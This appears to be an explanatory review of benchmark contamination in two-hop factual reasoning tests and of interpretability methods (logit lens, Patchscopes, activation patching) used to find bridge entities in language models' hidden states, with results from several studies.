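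Many facts become public before they officially begin. Wikidata dates an American presidency from the day the president takes office in January, but voters choose the president in November. Training data that ends in December would already include the "new" fact. Clubs often announce transfers before the player's contract starts, and companies name their next chief executive in advance. Using the date of the first public report would be safer, but that date is harder to find. When Lu and Setiawan tried to date the web pages that AVeriTeC supplies as evidence, they found a trustworthy publication date for only about 40% of the answers drawn from them.

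Some new facts are also predictable. A model may guess that a deputy will succeed a retiring leader, or that a coach will follow a player he has worked with before. A closed-book filter on the supposedly new questions would detect both problems.

AntiLeakBench's published questions cover changes up to August 2024, so models of late 2026 have probably already learned most of the facts they test. Building a new set would easily fix this. A more basic limit is that a model can't combine facts it has never learned, so a test on new facts has to supply them. That makes it a test of reading, which can't replace SOCRATES or Greenblatt's questions for measuring reasoning over a model's own knowledge.

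### Difficulties that the designs create

Greenblatt's approach is the best suited to that purpose, but it will probably become less reliable over time. He keeps the questions out of his public code and asks people not to post them, but the code that generates them is public. A developer could use it to produce thousands of similar questions with answers and train a model on them. The model might then store some of the answers. It might also learn to combine facts in these particular templates without getting better at ordinary two-hop questions, and a search for leaked answers would not detect that.

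The templates also test things besides composition. To find the Nobel laureate for "1900 + (atomic number of rubidium)", a model has to recall the number, add it to 1900 and then recall the winner. A model that knows both facts will still get the question wrong if it makes a mistake in the addition. Few people ask questions in that form, and most of the facts concern elements, ages, American states and a few prizes. Given how differently models did on countries and years in SOCRATES, a score on Greenblatt's test may be a poor guide to how well they would answer a question about where someone's mother was born.

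Altered questions have similar problems. Changing a number in a maths problem can turn an easy division into an awkward one, so that a model gets it wrong for reasons unrelated to memory. Placeholders make a sentence unlike normal writing. Testers can measure these effects with questions that are just as awkward but need no composition or never had a stored answer. For Greenblatt's test, they could ask who won the prize in "1900 + 37" and require an immediate answer. For the maths problems, they could make the same kind of number change to newly written problems that no model has seen. If models do just as badly on those questions, the awkward wording or harder arithmetic is probably the cause.

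## Looking for the intermediate answer inside the model

Even when questioning a model doesn't reveal a stored answer, the difference between recalling an answer and combining facts to reach it should be visible inside the network. To work out that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, a model should represent John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it represents Ono. A model that has stored "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" as a pair doesn't need to represent Lennon.

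Researchers therefore look for the bridge entity in the model's hidden states. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each input token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each state. A state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so both the token and the layer researchers examine matter.

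### Three tools

At its last layer, a model converts the hidden state into a probability for each token it could write next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a middle layer. If "John" gets a high probability partway through the question about "Imagine", the state probably encodes Lennon. The method is quick, but it is best at showing what the model is about to write, and the model should use a bridge entity without writing it.

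Patchscopes uses the model itself to describe a hidden state in words. Researchers give the model a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, "x". They replace the state at "x" with the one they want to examine and let the model continue. If it writes "John Lennon" and describes a musician, they count Lennon as encoded in that state.

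Activation patching tests whether the model uses a hidden state. Researchers replace the hidden state while the model is answering, often with the one from the same place in a different question, and see whether the answer changes. For example, they can ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but replace the hidden state at "Dallas" in one layer with the one from "Oakland". If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, information at that token and layer affects the answer.

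### Where models resolve each hop

In the study behind the Stevie Wonder example, Yang and colleagues used a version of the logit lens on Meta's Llama 2 models. They tested whether changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" made Wonder's name more probable in the later layers. About 70% of such changes had this effect, against 50% by chance. They then adjusted the hidden state to make the bridge entity more probable. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the question named the bridge entity. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

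Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the layer at which each entity first becomes readable. They looked for Lennon at the end of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last word of the query, "is". The table gives the share of queries where they found the entity, with the average layer where it first became readable in brackets. The queries had passed their checks for guessing, and the model knew both facts in the cases it answered wrong.

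| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Answer entity, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) |
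| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) |

In every model, the bridge entity appears on average before the answer, as expected if the model takes the hops in order. But it can be read from the hidden states almost as often when the model gets the query wrong as when it gets it right, and in Pythia 6.9B slightly more often. Finding the bridge entity in a hidden state is therefore poor evidence that the model used it to reach its answer.

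Biran and colleagues suspected that failures occur because the model identifies the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed next. They tested this by back-patching, which means inserting a hidden state from a later layer at the same token in an earlier layer and letting the model run on from there. For 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

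That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve, because Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs, and some might produce the right answer by accident, especially if that answer already ranked a close second. Comparing the results with those from the same number of random disturbances would show how much of the improvement comes from giving the model a second pass. The results still fit the timing explanation, as does the success of some looped networks.

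### Countries and years

The SOCRATES study found that models did far better on questions whose bridge entity was a country than on those where it was a year. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to check whether the hidden states of Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, showed a similar difference. They examined questions for which the model could recall both facts, and looked for the bridge entity at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

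This would happen if the model fails the year questions because it doesn't form a clear representation of the year. But it could also happen because countries are easier to read with this method. The second prompt lists names with descriptions, and "Cambodia" fits that format more naturally than "1984". Patchscopes can also produce common names at random, and a country is more likely to appear by chance than a particular year. Yang and colleagues replaced the Syria entry in the prompt with the video game StarCraft so that the prompt wouldn't bias the output toward countries. They could also have measured how often the method recovers "1984" from a sentence that states the year. If it often fails there too, the difference is weak evidence about reasoning.

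### When the answer appears before the bridge

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch so they could watch it change from memorising answers to combining facts. They made up 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The network learned all 40,000 facts, along with 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of those facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

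The network first memorised the training questions. Much later, it began to answer new questions that joined two practised facts, and eventually got them all right. Later still, it got over 80% of questions right when only the first fact was unpractised, but it almost never succeeded when the second was unpractised, however long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at different stages of training. During memorisation, the answer became probable before the network had clearly represented the bridge entity, which suggests that it was recalling whole answers. Once the network could answer new questions, the bridge entity came first. It was clear by layer 5, at the token for the first relation, and the answer's probability started to rise at layer 6, at the token for the second.

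They also tested whether the network used the bridge entity. They replaced the entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different fact. If the network has one general representation of the entity, the swap should not change its answer. Early in training, it usually did. The answer stayed the same more often as the network began to answer new questions, first with states from practised facts and then with states from unpractised ones. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network wasn't ignoring that position.

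Another experiment helps to explain why an unpractised second fact is difficult. Zhang and colleagues blocked the second relation's token from using information from the preceding token, three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the lower layers seriously impaired recall, while blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, blocking layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy nearly to zero, while blocking the lower layers had almost no effect. The network had learned to look up single facts in its lower layers, but by the time it had the bridge entity, only the upper layers were left to look up the second fact.

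When the upper four layers shared their parameters with the lower four, the network could use the same facts in both sets of layers. It answered 97% of the questions with an unpractised second fact and 84% of those with two unpractised facts. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. Zhang and Chen's ordinary looped networks failed a similar test, but those networks trained on fewer two-hop sentences per fact.

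Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied almost the same network and reported a conflicting result for the memorisation stage. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, they found that the bridge was already readable in 92.1% of cases, for practised facts and at the same layer and token. Yet moving the state at that position into another question almost never produced the answer that the bridge implied. The two studies measured readability differently and may have looked at different moments, so the conflict could be smaller than it seems.

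A readable bridge is also less informative because of how both studies write their questions. A single fact and a two-hop question both start with an entity and a relation, and the two-hop question then adds a second relation. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the state at the first relation is identical in both. A readable bridge there shows that the network has learned the first fact, which a single-hop check would also show. The patching result is better evidence, and both studies agree that early in training, the network can't carry a bridge entity over from one context to another.

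### Layer-order inversion

If models work through the hops in order, the bridge entity should always become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on longer chains from MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The paper used Patchscopes on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3 8B, keeping only questions where the model got both the whole chain and each individual fact right.

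The table gives the average first layer at which the first bridge entity was readable at the end of the head entity, and the average first layer at which the final answer was readable at the end of the question. The last column gives the share of questions in which the answer appeared at a strictly earlier layer than the bridge entity, among those where both were readable.

| Hops | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3, first bridge | Llama 3, answer | Llama 3, answer earlier |
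|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared before the intermediate answers in most cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't generally resolve one hop after another. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later in the chain, and that deeper layers select the answer.

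The averages support this less strongly than the name suggests. The order reverses only for Llama 3 on four-hop questions when measured against the first bridge. Liu and colleagues also warn that Patchscopes often produces random text from early layers, and that this text may contain common countries or cities. Looking for the earliest appearance makes this problem worse, because a single accidental match can count as the first appearance. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 shrank from about 1.4 layers to 0.2, or to 0.8 if they chose the top 10% separately for each question. Checking how early a wrong answer of the same kind appears would show how much of the effect is noise.

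Even if the inversion is real, the questions had passed a single-hop check but no check for guessing or co-occurrence, so some of the early answers may come from the shortcuts that such filters are meant to remove. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model takes a shortcut when it relies directly on this early recall. Their results may therefore be better evidence of how models answer unfiltered questions than of how they combine facts when no shortcut is available.

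To test whether the early signal matters, they damaged individual states and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, damage to early layers at the end of the question did more harm than damage at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The same early-layer damage did much less harm in Llama 3. Llama 3 has the clearest inversion, yet it appears to depend less on the early signal, which is another reason not to infer a model's method from the order in which entities become readable.

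### Swapping the bridge entity

The Dallas question shows how a causal test can correct a reading. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B answers questions about the capital of the state or country containing a city, using 25 American and 30 international questions that the model got right. It used the logit lens and a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer usually affects the output.

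The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" and its equivalents at the city's name from about layer 7, but the logit lens showed them only from layer 22. A researcher using only the logit lens could easily have concluded that the model doesn't identify the state until late in its processing.

Zahedi and colleagues then removed the "Texas" component from the hidden state at "Dallas" and added a stronger "California" component, leaving the rest of that hidden state unchanged. The model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 such swaps, and the equivalent figure for the international questions was 98%. "Texas" was also readable in the hidden state at the last word of the question, but swapping it there produced the new capital at most 8% of the time. For the Dallas question, that swap made the model answer "California" instead of naming the capital.

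The order in which the country and the capital appear inside the model can mislead, as the international questions show. At the last word, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of these questions, which suggests a stored link between city and capital. But swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer almost every time, so the model evidently could go through the country even where the order suggested a direct link.

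This doesn't prove that the model normally uses the intermediate answer. Zahedi and colleagues added the new entity at four times the strength of the old one, which might override a stored answer that the model would otherwise use. Removing "Texas" without adding anything would test whether the model needs it. If the model still answers "Austin", it has another way to produce that answer.

The result also depends on what researchers replace. Copying the whole internal state from "Oakland" would lead to "Sacramento" even if the model had memorised every city with its state capital, because the copy includes the city. Replacing only the bridge leaves the head entity, Dallas, in place, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin should still give "Austin".

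Other studies have added useful controls. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that, in a looped network answering ten-hop questions, replacing an intermediate state with one for the same entity reached by a different route preserved the answer in at least 98% of cases. Patching itself therefore did little damage. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but not when the question names it. This comparison helps separate heads that link the hops from those used for any factual question.

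### When the bridge entity can't be found

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a clearly readable trace of the intermediate answer when Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but none when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the strength of this trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). It was much more closely related to whether a single fixed shift could turn the model's representation of the input into that of the answer (r² = 0.65). Where such a shift worked well, there tended to be no trace of the intermediate answer.

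They interpret this as a direct route from film to year. The model could instead represent the director in a form that the logit lens misses. They got similar results with a version of Patchscopes, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Zahedi and colleagues found a case where a lens misses information that the model's state contains. In simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite, swaps based on either lens worked at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole state from another word worked 80 to 88% of the time, so the state did contain the word. Shi's experiments with altered facts also suggest this, since models could use a bridge entity once it was in a suitable form. Finding no trace of the intermediate answer is therefore a reason to suspect that the model has stored the final answer, but not enough reason to discard the question.

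### Adding a causal test to the filters

Unlike behavioural filters, a causal test can provide positive evidence that the bridge entity affects the answer. It can also expose stored answers that pass those filters. In the SOCRATES team's example about the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based, researchers could replace "Cambodia" with "Japan" in the hidden state. A model that works through the country should then switch to Japan's anthem, while one that has linked the university directly to "Nokor Reach" should keep its answer.

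If the answer doesn't change, the swap itself may have failed. Zahedi and colleagues found that swaps at the city's name stopped working once the information had spread to later tokens, and failed for words the lens couldn't read. Researchers can try the same swap on a question that names Cambodia directly, to see whether it can change the anthem the model gives at all. Without that check, they could reject a question that the model had answered by reasoning.

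The work is also much harder to scale than asking shortened questions. Zahedi and colleagues used one small model, fixed wording and names that fit in a single token. Most importantly, these tests require access to the model's internal states. Anthropic's researchers had that access when they ran the Dallas test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zahedi and colleagues recount that replacing Texas with California also led that model to answer Sacramento. Outsiders can't run such tests on the closed models that did best on SOCRATES and on Greenblatt's questions. They can run causal tests on open models, but finding that an open model works through the country doesn't show that a closed one does.
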